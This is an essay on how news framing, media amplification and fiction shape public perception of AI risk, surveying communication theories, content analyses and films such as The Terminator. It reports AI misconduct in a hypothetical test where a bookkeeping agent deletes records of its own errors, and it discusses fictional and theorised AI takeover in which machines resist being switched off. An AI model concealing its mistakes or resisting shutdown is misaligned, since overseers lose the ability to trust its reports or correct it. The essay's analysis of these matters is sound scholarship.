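# How the public reads AI risk: news framing, media amplification and fiction

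## From finding to reader: terms and theories

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) appears mostly in technical papers, company documents and expert statements, which few members of the public read. People learn of the findings through headlines, social media posts and broadcasts. A field of study that draws on communication research, psychology and political science examines what happens to findings on their way to the public and how people interpret them. The field is young. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. The field's main theories are older, and scholars first developed them to study election campaigns, nuclear accidents and television drama.

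### The path of a finding

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and plans to sell it for bookkeeping. In 200 simulated runs, the testers tell the agent that meeting the deadline matters more than anything else. In 12 of those runs, it makes an error and then deletes the record of it. In another 200 runs without that instruction, it never does so. Nobody knows how often this would happen in a real office.

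The developer publishes the result in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safety measures. The test takes up a page of the card and one sentence of its summary: under pressure, the agent sometimes deleted records of its own errors. That sentence leaves out the comparison runs and the figure of 12 in 200.

A reporter writes the first news story from that summary and adds a comment from an outside critic. The story may keep the words "under pressure" but leave out that the testers applied the pressure on purpose, in a simulation. An editor then needs a headline of seven or eight words and chooses "AI agent covered up its own mistakes". The headline uses anthropomorphic language, meaning words that give an AI system human traits. "Covered up" implies a motive, which nobody tested for. People share the headline on social media without the story.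 A television presenter credits the result to "scientists", although the only source is the company that makes the product.

By now the reader has little information and fills the gaps with a cultural script, a familiar story pattern such as the creation that turns on its maker, which is older than *Frankenstein*. An official hears about the matter from a worried constituent or a staff briefing and must decide whether to hold a hearing. If there is one, reporters will cover it, and the finding will reach the public again, this time with an official's authority attached.

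An expert's warning reaches readers by the same route, and along the way it can lose the speaker's degree of confidence, the period the speaker had in mind, and any mention of the speaker's interest in the outcome. Wording can also understate a finding. If the developer had described the deletions as "occasional logging irregularities", there might have been no story.

Research on health news has measured some of the early steps between finding and reader. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related news stories. Where the research had found only a correlation, a third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the article did. When a release overstated the cause,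 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* notes that reporters routinely reuse releases without much checking. Overstatement brought the universities no clear gain in coverage.

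This does not prove that the releases caused the overstatement, since a reporter could have picked it up in an interview with the same enthusiastic scientist. AI companies also differ from universities. A system card may have no peer-reviewed article to check its summary against, and a company with a product to sell has reasons to understate a finding as well as to overstate it.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) provides laboratory evidence for the later steps. In its experiments, people passed messages about a risk from one person to the next. The messages gradually lost content, but the sense of danger spread and grew as people influenced one another.

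### Frames

What a text keeps and what it drops usually follows a pattern, and the name for that pattern is a frame. To frame, according to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Frames can do four jobs. They define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given frame need not do all four. Here is the bookkeeping result as a story about loss of control:

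> In tests, an AI agent concealed its errors from the people supervising it. Critics call the result an early sign of machines escaping human control, blame a reckless race between laboratories, and want a halt to more powerful models.

And here it is as a story about a careless company:

> A software firm told its bookkeeping program to put deadlines above everything else, and the program deleted error records. Consumer groups accuse the firm of negligence and want outside audits before the product goes on sale.

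In the loss-of-control story, the problem is concealment, the cause is the machine, laboratories are to blame for racing, and the remedy is to stop. In the careless-company story, the problem is false accounts, the cause is an instruction that a person typed, a single firm is to blame, and the remedy is audits. Given that the critics and consumer groups exist, neither story contains a false sentence. But both leave out the simulation and the 200 uneventful runs, and the loss-of-control story also leaves out the instruction. Entman argued that such omissions can guide an audience as much as what a text includes. Some scholars think that omitting the human role is especially common with AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans who drive the harm.

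Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22 percent chose the certain option when the same programs were described in terms of deaths. The result does not carry over neatly to news, because the two versions of the disease problem are logically identical and two news stories almost never are. A reader who reacts differently to the two bookkeeping stories may simply be responding to different facts.

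Readers may not adopt the frame a text presents. Entman located frames in four places (the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture) and warned that salience depends on what receivers already believe. The claim that framing matters for AI therefore has to be tested on readers. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the loss-of-control story or the careless-company story. If framing matters, the two groups should differ in whom they blame and which remedy they prefer.

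### Agenda setting and amplification

The amount of coverage may also affect readers. Agenda setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw ran the first test of this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were not firmly committed to a candidate, to name the main issues. They also coded the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in prominent news items and the voters' ranking of them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

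That number is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers a handful of issues and compares voters as a group with the media as a group, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that it did not prove the hypothesis. In a later overview, McCombs reported that the vast majority of such comparisons give correlations of 0.50 or better, and took this to reflect substantial influence. But correlations would also be high if editors followed their readers, or if both followed events, so it matters which changes first. If agenda setting applies to AI, a surge of stories, whether cheerful or gloomy, should raise the share of people who call AI an important issue in the following weeks. If the share stays flat, or climbs before the surge, agenda setting is the wrong explanation.

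Later agenda-setting research moved from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw acknowledged in *Agenda-Setting Research* (2004) that this brings it close to framing. Agenda-setting and framing are still worth distinguishing, because a month of heavy coverage could make AI seem more important without making anyone more afraid of it.

The social amplification of risk framework deals with how afraid people become. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause an uproar, while smoking and radon gas in homes cause so little. They argue that signals about a risk pass through "stations": the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, circles of friends and colleagues, and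 public agencies. Each station filters what it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends on a new message. Concern may rise in the process (amplification) or fall (attenuation). It tends to rise with the volume of information, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation and symbolic associations such as the mushroom cloud.

Events also have what the framework calls signal value, which depends on what they seem to reveal about the hazard. A train crash may kill many people but alarm few beyond their families, because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that worse is coming. A resignation on grounds of conscience can have the same effect, since people may take it to mean that managers are hiding something.

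The consequences then ripple outward from the people directly affected to the company, the industry and beyond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were at first delighted, but consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent worldwide, regardless of who had made it.

Amplification does not mean exaggeration. Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, and they thought public alarm sometimes corrects a technical assessment that was too narrow. This applies especially to AI, because experts disagree so widely about the larger dangers that there is no agreed baseline for measuring distortion.

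The framework's obvious weakness is that it can accommodate nearly any result. It can explain a rise in concern as stations amplifying the signal and a fall as stations attenuating it. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, called it "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and reported that some critics consider it untestable. The idea of ripples still implies that a serious incident at one AI company should lower trust in rival companies that had no part in it. Surveys taken before and after an incident could show that trust in those rivals did not fall.

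### Technology panics

Some observers think the alarm over AI is a moral panic, a short burst of widely shared, hostile concern out of proportion to the threat. The idea goes back to the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who in 1972 described how a person, group or thing comes to look like a danger to society's values, how editors, politicians and religious leaders denounce it, and how the matter then fades from view.

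Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, adapted this to new technologies. One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben's cycle has four stages. Society grows worried about a new technology. Politicians respond by turning to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory from the last technology to build on. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to a newer technology.

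The comparison with AI is loose. Orben wrote mainly about children and their leisure, and moral panics are mostly about people without power, while the critics consider themselves immune. A warning that AI may kill everybody includes the people who give it. Lists of past panics are also selective, because they feature novels and the radio but leave out the alarms that proved right, such as the one over asbestos.

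Judging whether a concern is out of proportion requires an independent estimate of the threat, which is what the parties dispute. The course of public concern is easier to check. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that urged governments to hold off on regulating generative AI, predicted that fears would rise, peak and then decline as people grew familiar with the technology. If fear and use both kept rising, that would count against the prediction, as long as its defenders name a date by which the decline should have begun. Dutch researchers have since tested the moral panic account against news and opinion data.

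### Cultivation

Unlike the theories so far, which concern news, cultivation theory concerns stories. Developed by George Gerbner and colleagues in the 1970s, it holds that repeated exposure to television and film gradually shapes what people believe about the real world. Its central proposition, as Potter (1994) puts it in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, is that people who report watching more television should be more likely than those who report watching less to hold beliefs that match the world on the screen. To test this, researchers might ask both groups to estimate the chance of becoming a crime victim. As AURA Lab's *Cultivation theory* explains, they then check whether viewing still predicts the more "television-like" answer after allowing for age, education and other factors.

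Applied fairly to AI, the theory predicts that heavy viewers of hostile-machine films will rate an AI catastrophe as likelier than otherwise similar light viewers do. A cruder prediction is that people who watch many films about robots will think worse of robots, since many film robots turn murderous. There is already evidence against the cruder version. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* reported, as a preliminary finding, that people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes. Perhaps people who like robots go to see films about them, in which case the correlation isn't evidence of the films' effect. Or perhaps it matters which films people see, since the same study linked *Wall-E* and *Bicentennial Man* with warmer views. A literature review in Hungarian, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concluded that science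 fiction serves as a frame of reference for AI but that its influence on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

### Two narratives of risk

Most arguments about AI coverage depend on the contrast between two accounts of the danger. In the existential risk narrative, AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity, typically because advanced systems escape human control. Leading AI scientists and company heads expressed this view most briefly in a one-sentence statement in May 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The immediate harms narrative focuses on damage already happening, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

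Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people's answers about existential risks and immediate harms form separate clusters, so scholars did not simply impose the distinction. A person can still accept both. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises work by Gilardi and colleagues that lists a "balanced" narrative accepting both, along with an accelerationist one in which the benefits of rapid development outweigh minimal risks.

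Public debate often treats existential risk and the immediate harms of AI as rivals. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That demand relies on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms. The hypothesis covers both individuals, who might worry less about bias after reading about extinction, and institutions, which might move money, expertise and regulatory effort from immediate harms to existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that evidence against distraction in individuals does not settle whether institutions shift their resources in this way.

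### What each method can answer

Much of the confusion about media effects comes from using a method to answer questions it cannot answer. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, 12.4 percent on survey experiments and 3.2 percent on analysis of news media. Surveys, the most common method, cannot by themselves show whether coverage changed anyone's mind. Content analysis can mislead too, as Entman pointed out, because coders who only count positive and negative statements miss which ones a reader would notice.

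| Method | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content analysis | Code many texts for topics, tone, frames or sources | What did the coverage contain, and how did it change? |
| Case report | Trace one story from its source through later versions | Where did a detail drop out or creep in? |
| Survey | Question a sample of people at one time | What do people believe, and which beliefs and viewing habits go together? |
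| Interviews and focus groups | Let people explain their views at length | How do people reason about AI, and which stories do they draw on? |
| Survey experiment | Give different texts to randomly chosen groups | Does this text change people's answers, at least shortly after they read it? |
| Tracking study | Measure news and opinion repeatedly | Which moved first, and did the change last? |
| Policy tracing | Compare coverage with speeches, hearings and laws | Did officials take up the story, and what did they do next? |

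## What fiction supplies: studies of stories and myths

If readers fill the gaps in a news story with plots they already know, it matters which plots those are. Literary scholars and historians collect novels, plays, films and myths about intelligent machines and look for what recurs.

### Four hopes and their fears

Several later studies have used a scheme from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Cave and Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly Western, and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear.

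Immortality is the hope that AI will keep people alive and well for far longer than they naturally would be. The corresponding fear, inhumanity, is that someone who lives on with the help of machines may stop being the same person, or a person at all. Both appear in an episode of the television series *Westworld*, in which a rich man named Delos tries to escape death with a copy of his mind in an artificial body. The copies never work properly, and the experimenters make and destroy more than a hundred over several decades, as Vice recounted.

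Ease is the hope of freedom from work, and obsolescence is the fear that nobody will need people for anything. In the film *Wall-E*, machines do everything for the passengers of a spaceship, who travel around in reclining chairs and have almost forgotten how to walk. Gratification is the hope for a machine that makes perfect company, and alienation is the fear that people will come to prefer it to one another. This fear already appears in E.T.A. Hoffmann's 1816 story "The Sandman", in which a student neglects his fiancée for the beautiful Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, goes mad and eventually kills himself.

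The last hope is dominance, in which AI gives one side better weapons that protect whatever else it has gained. The matching fear is uprising, in which the weapons turn on their owners. One example is Skynet, the villain of *The Terminator*, which starts out as an American defence computer.

In every pair, the hope becomes the fear when people lose control. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal suggested that a machine able to fulfil these hopes would need humanlike qualities, which would also let it refuse. A perfect companion, for example, has to notice what its owner feels and act without instructions, and a machine that can do this might also get bored.

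The scheme is a little too tidy, since dominance is a hope only for the side that has the weapons. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked the British public about all eight ideas in *Scary Robots* (2019), two of the four "hopes" (dominance and gratification) worried more people than they excited. The scheme also cannot show who took ideas from whom, because the 300 works mix novels with predictions by engineers and journalists.

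### The rebellion script

Uprising is the most influential of the eight, but the earliest stories don't include it. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, traces the history back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden maidens with minds of their own who serve him faithfully. Another of his creations in Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos, throws stones at pirates off Crete. In later European legends, scholars such as Roger Bacon build a bronze head that can answer any question. The head never rebels, but the stories end badly, sometimes because a terrified layman smashes it, and the lesson is that mortals shouldn't have such power.

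Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the figure of the rebellious creation. Her creature is made of flesh rather than machinery, and it starts killing only after its maker deserts it and strangers attack it. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells its maker. Ambrus, in *Creators and Creatures*, reads the novel as a story about the moral relation between a maker and what he makes, following a pattern that goes back to Genesis. People remember the monster but have mostly forgotten that its maker deserted it. Isaac Asimov, who wrote many stories about well-behaved robots, gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the resulting fear that creations will turn on their makers.

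A century later, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and replaced one creature's revenge with a general revolt. Its robots are also biological rather than metal. Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) notes that Čapek later insisted in a letter that he had imagined biological machines. The play is at least as much about labour as about technology. The robots are factory-made workers, and *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* summarises the plot as one in which "oppressed robots revolt and wipe out humanity".

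Two films then portrayed the dangerous machine as a computer without a body. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, speaks calmly and shows no obvious hatred of anyone, but kills all but one of the crew. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. Colossus finds its Soviet counterpart, links up with it, fires a missile when the two governments cut the connection, and announces that it will run the world. It promises to end war and famine, and appears to mean it.

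*The Terminator* (1984) put the body back. A defence system becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and sends metal skeletons to hunt down the survivors. Of the five works, it is the only one with all the features that people now associate with an AI takeover:

| Work | Malice | Body | Sudden awakening | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | Yes, after people reject the creature | Yes, of flesh | No, it learns slowly | No |
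| *R.U.R.* | Yes, against the masters | Yes, of artificial flesh | No, an engineer alters the robots over time | Yes |
| *2001* | Doubtful | Only the ship | No | No |
| *Colossus* | No | No | Yes, soon after people switch it on | No, it rules by nuclear threat |
| *The Terminator* | Yes | Yes, metal under flesh | Yes | Yes |

So readers mostly interpret news about AI through one film, The Terminator. According to the Royal Society's report, many British news outlets prefer a picture of the Terminator for articles on AI safety.

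Fiction adds ideas that the imaginary test of the bookkeeping agent doesn't support. Malice makes the agent's deletion of its error records look like a plot against its supervisors. The picture beside the article shows a piece of office software with a steel skull. The idea of an awakening makes the result look like the moment when the program began to think for itself, and the idea of a war makes it look like the first move in one.

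### Takeover without malice

Researchers who warn that AI could take over have complained about this script for years. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, wrote that nearly all careful accounts of the danger reject the idea of a robot uprising and attribute the danger to indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. A very capable AI might treat people in the same way.

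In the standard illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a well-meaning team builds a superintelligent machine whose one overriding goal is to make paperclips. The machine then starts turning the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. The argument has three steps. First, people give a system, or train into it, a goal that leaves out something they care about. Second, the system becomes good enough at pursuing the goal that people can't easily stop it. Third, having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the system comes into conflict with people who want those resources or want to be able to switch it off. The system doesn't need to hate anyone or be conscious for any of this to happen. It doesn't need a body either, if it can act through computers and people.

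Any of the steps may fail. Eden pointed out that the best-known argument for a drive to self-preservation, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, assumes particular circumstances and a system that improves itself and pursues a fixed measure of success. But Eden found that critics often objected to *The Terminator* and thought they had objected to these assumptions.

The films and the argument overlap more than some of the researchers like to admit. Both involve badly chosen goals. In Chubb, Reed and Cowling's *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), a scientist describes HAL's killings as "an error of specification", because the system ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. Colossus is an even better example, since it does roughly what its builders asked for. Both also involve machines that resist being switched off. HAL turns on the astronauts after learning that they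 plan to disconnect it, and in *Terminator 2* Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down. Some researchers also expect AI to improve very fast once it can improve itself, which resembles the sudden awakening in the films, although the jump is in ability rather than self-awareness. Both the films and the argument also include the possibility that humanity loses everything.

The films, then, mostly get the motive wrong. The motive might make little difference to the people harmed, but it matters a good deal for prevention. Someone who fears malice will watch for a machine that seems hostile, and could miss one that has a badly chosen goal but seems helpful and scores well on every test.

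Some people dispute that the argument is independent of the stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) holds that tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people "say more about us than they do about language models". Researchers' own list of concerns is similar, but a prediction's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it. Testing AI systems is the way to find out whether they resist being switched off, though the stories complicate even these tests because language models learn from text that includes them.

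### The stories experts say are missing

The Royal Society's report gives some practical reasons why such a narrow set of plots dominates. Films need actors with bodies, so the machines get bodies too. Studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes. Stories also need conflict, and a world in which AI works well and everybody is content offers little of it. The exceptions tend to be books. In E.M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", an AI system is spread through the whole of society, and people worship it until it breaks down. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machine minds run a civilisation.

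Workshop participants worried that if the public pictures AI as humanoid robots, it may overlook biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a plot, and governments may regulate the wrong thing. However, some of those who discussed nuclear power said that frightening stories had helped to build a concern for safety into that industry.

These are the judgments of informed people, and the report says that it is not a systematic review. Its claims about effects on audiences have weaker support. It states that the *Terminator* films have "been shaping the public perception of AI since 1984" but offers no audience research as evidence. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, then quote the line as something generally understood. The claim may be true, but a study of stories can establish only that a film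 exists, what happens in it and perhaps how often other works copy it. Researchers have to ask or test viewers to learn whether the film changed anyone's mind.

In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, the arts and other fields to find out which stories about AI are not being told. The interviewees thought that the usual stories go to one of two extremes. The positive ones are far too optimistic or treat AI as magic, and the negative ones feature either a superintelligence that takes over or machines that take people's jobs. The interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL.

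The interviewees felt a lack of stories about ordinary use, between the extremes. One said AI does much of its good work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where storytellers and most of the public spend little time. Another, whose eyesight is too poor to drive, was looking forward to self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea. More than half wanted stories about AI in art and creative work. One spoke of a "story crisis". The researchers put the phrase in their title but then doubted it, because the problem seemed to them more chronic than sudden.

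A useful check on any story about AI, proposed by one scientist, is to replace "AI" with "software" and see whether the story still makes sense. "Software deleted error records" does, but "software covered up its own mistakes" sounds odd, which shows how much "covered up" was adding. The check works less well for agents that choose their own steps, because "software" suggests a program that does only what someone programmed it to do.

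Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews are better evidence of what academics disliked about AI stories than of what the stories contain. They asked which narratives were missing, which prompted people to name some. Some of the material is also out of date. Almost all the interviewees considered superintelligence fictional, and one called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Their confidence about what was fiction suggests that their list of realistic stories needs revising too.

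### Fearful West, friendly East?

Most of this work covers stories in English, so it leaves open whether the rebellion script is peculiar to the West. Many people think it is. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, an essay by a Japanese writer, links the difference in attitudes to religion and the history of industry, and recalls that the city of Niiza officially registered the cartoon robot Astro Boy as a resident. According to the Royal Society's report, the machine that stands for AI is the Terminator in Britain and Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, in Japan.

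Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, make a similar case for China. Western science fiction became darker from the 1960s, with rebels fighting governments that control people through technology. Mainland China missed this change because it was largely closed to foreign culture at the time. Chinese readers had mostly read Soviet science fiction for children, and one of the two writers remembers deciding on a career in robotics after reading about service robots in such a book.

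The contrast is weaker across a wider range of stories. The West also produced R2-D2, Wall-E and the Jetsons' robot maid, and a Terminator is the hero of *Terminator 2*. Fung and Etienne themselves treat Japan as an exception to the friendly East, with its doomsday mood and dark cyberpunk animation. Some of Japan's friendly machines are also poor evidence of trust in AI. Tetsujin 28, a giant robot from a 1956 comic, works by remote control, so it has no will of its own and cannot rebel.

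Some scholars think that "robot-loving Japan" is partly a story that people have promoted. According to the summary in Gray (2026), *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, Jennifer Robertson found that government and corporate messages shaped how the public imagines robots, and Selma Šabanović found that Japanese robotics researchers built a story of national uniqueness around their work. Gray wants to take the roboticists' own accounts more seriously. People she interviewed cited Doraemon and Shinto beliefs to explain their warmth towards robots, and she treats these explanations as how they understand their work, but not as proof of a single Japanese outlook.

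Attitudes also divide less neatly than the two characters suggest. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) compared university staff in Japan and the United States and found their responses similar enough to doubt that attitudes explain why Japan has so many robots. They thought economic structure, government policy and religion, among other things, explained it better. A later review, *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* (2023), did find Asians more accepting of algorithms than Westerners. It suggested history, religion and exposure to the technology as reasons, so fiction is only one of several possible explanations even where attitudes differ.

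Bode and colleagues made the most direct comparison, surveying about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. They asked how much four stories about AI in war, including one of an AI uprising, had influenced respondents. Japanese respondents said the uprising story had influenced them only modestly, and 34 percent said none of the four had. That fits the idea that people in the East are friendlier towards robots. But in open-ended answers, most of the Japanese respondents who wrote something substantive were negative, and only one said anything good about AI weapons. Several simply wrote that they were against war. The survey asked about weapons, so it is weak evidence of how Japanese people feel about household robots, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

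India's films are a less reliable guide to its respondents' opinions. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named Indian works, especially *Robot* (*Enthiran* in Tamil), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*, which echo the uprising story. In *Robot*, much like in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a scientist's creation acquires feelings, is rejected and turns to killing. The creation is an android built for the army, which falls in love and ends up leading a murderous force of its own copies. Yet the Indian respondents were more excited about military AI than those in the other three countries, and some hoped it would protect their soldiers.

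## Counting the coverage: content analyses of AI news

Some critics say the press promotes AI by repeating whatever companies announce, while others say it spreads doom with pictures of the Terminator and headlines about extinction. Nielsen describes both complaints in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Many computer scientists in industry privately resent what they see as relentlessly negative coverage, he writes, and the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented an "AI panic" in some quarters. Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, complains that news organisations hype AI in every boom without looking up what they wrote in earlier ones.

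Anyone can find articles that support either complaint, so it helps to count. For the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the counts mostly support the complaint that the press promotes AI. Since then, more of the coverage has been about danger, usually fraud, fakery or lost jobs, and only occasionally extinction.

### How a count works

In a content analysis of AI news, researchers choose outlets and dates, search an archive for terms such as "artificial intelligence", and discard articles that mention AI only in passing. Then they write a codebook, a set of rules for sorting the remaining articles. For example, an article might count as negative if it gives more weight to harms than to benefits. Two or more people apply the rules separately to the same articles, and the researchers measure how much their answers agree beyond chance. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha,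 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.80 or more is generally considered good.

High agreement shows that the coders understood the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be poor. If the codebook has a category for "AI out of control" and none for "company gave a bad instruction", two careful coders could agree perfectly and both misclassify the story about the careless software firm whose bookkeeping agent deleted error records.

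Reading 40,000 articles takes too long, so researchers increasingly have a language model sort them and check its accuracy against people on a small sample. That accuracy varies. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, had two coders sort 1,060 short descriptions of harms, and the coders agreed closely (alpha = 0.97). OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the same descriptions and scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers kept the six categories in which the model had caught at least 70 percent of the cases and dropped the other six.

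### Before ChatGPT: news from the makers

In one of the longest counts, Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality*, they found growing concern about losing control of AI, but also hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Chuan and colleagues studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) group that study with others in which productivity and efficiency got far more attention than governance or ethics.

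In Britain, a team at the Reuters Institute found in 2018 that nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A Canadian team similarly found that the country's newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics. Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 published studies, and Nielsen reports that most of these found that coverage had grown strongly, was largely positive about AI and framed it in economic terms.

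*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites research on 30 years of British and American coverage, in which ten scholars took up 70 percent of the space given to AI experts. Only 6 percent of the experts were women, and industry experts had an edge over academic ones. The reporting was also concentrated among a small group. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that another team collected from four British and American outlets over 11 years.

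In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on sources. They coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent.

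Tone depended heavily on who was quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent stressed its benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers talking about their own systems as having a stake. People from business appeared in 155 of the 208 articles and activists in eight.

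This does not prove that sources sway reporters. A reporter writing about a promising product will call the people who make it, and a reporter looking into a wrongful arrest probably won't. Reporters can also resist their sources. Journalists at the New York Times added criticisms of their own, so 38 percent of its articles that quoted only interested parties still stressed costs, compared with 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

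Although the press that year relied on the makers of AI for much of its news, its positive tone rarely amounted to hype. Few of the articles made grandiose promises, and more of them expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier ones. More than half mentioned things that AI did badly. Only five articles raised the fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

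### After ChatGPT: more news, more danger

ChatGPT changed the amount of AI news even more than the tone. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, for the six months on either side of the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. A program then looked for danger-related language, such as words for warnings, weapons and crimes, in every sentence that mentioned AI. (The researchers call these word patterns "frames", in a linguist's sense that has little to do with Entman's.)

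The share of articles containing some of this language rose from 37.7 percent before the release to 44.8 percent afterwards. Because the total number of articles also grew, the number containing such language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share hadn't risen, there would still have been about 317 a month. Readers therefore saw far more talk of danger mainly because there was far more coverage of AI. According to Kasperson and colleagues, volume alone can raise concern.

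Part of the rise in the share may be an artefact. Articles published after the release mentioned AI a third more often, which gave them more chances to include a danger word. The mix of sites also changed, since only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months. But danger-related language also grew from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all the language the program labelled, which longer discussions of AI can't explain.

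Two annotators then read 400 sentences that contained danger words, half from before the release and half from after. One annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other annotator's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific misuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to around 30 percent of the sentences. When a warning about "the dangers of AI" doesn't specify any, readers have to supply their own, and they can draw on many examples from films.

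Anthropomorphic language, by contrast, became less common by at least one measure. The share of sentences describing AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22 percent to 2.33 percent, even though reporters could now quote chatbots. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest this was because the term "AI" had spread into broader contexts, such as stories about executives and politicians. The number of these sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, and the program did not search for human names or pronouns.

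Other counts from the period don't show that alarm dominated the coverage. In Spain, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026) examined 2,705 texts that six newspapers published in the year after the release and found 878 statements about specific risks, about one for every three texts.

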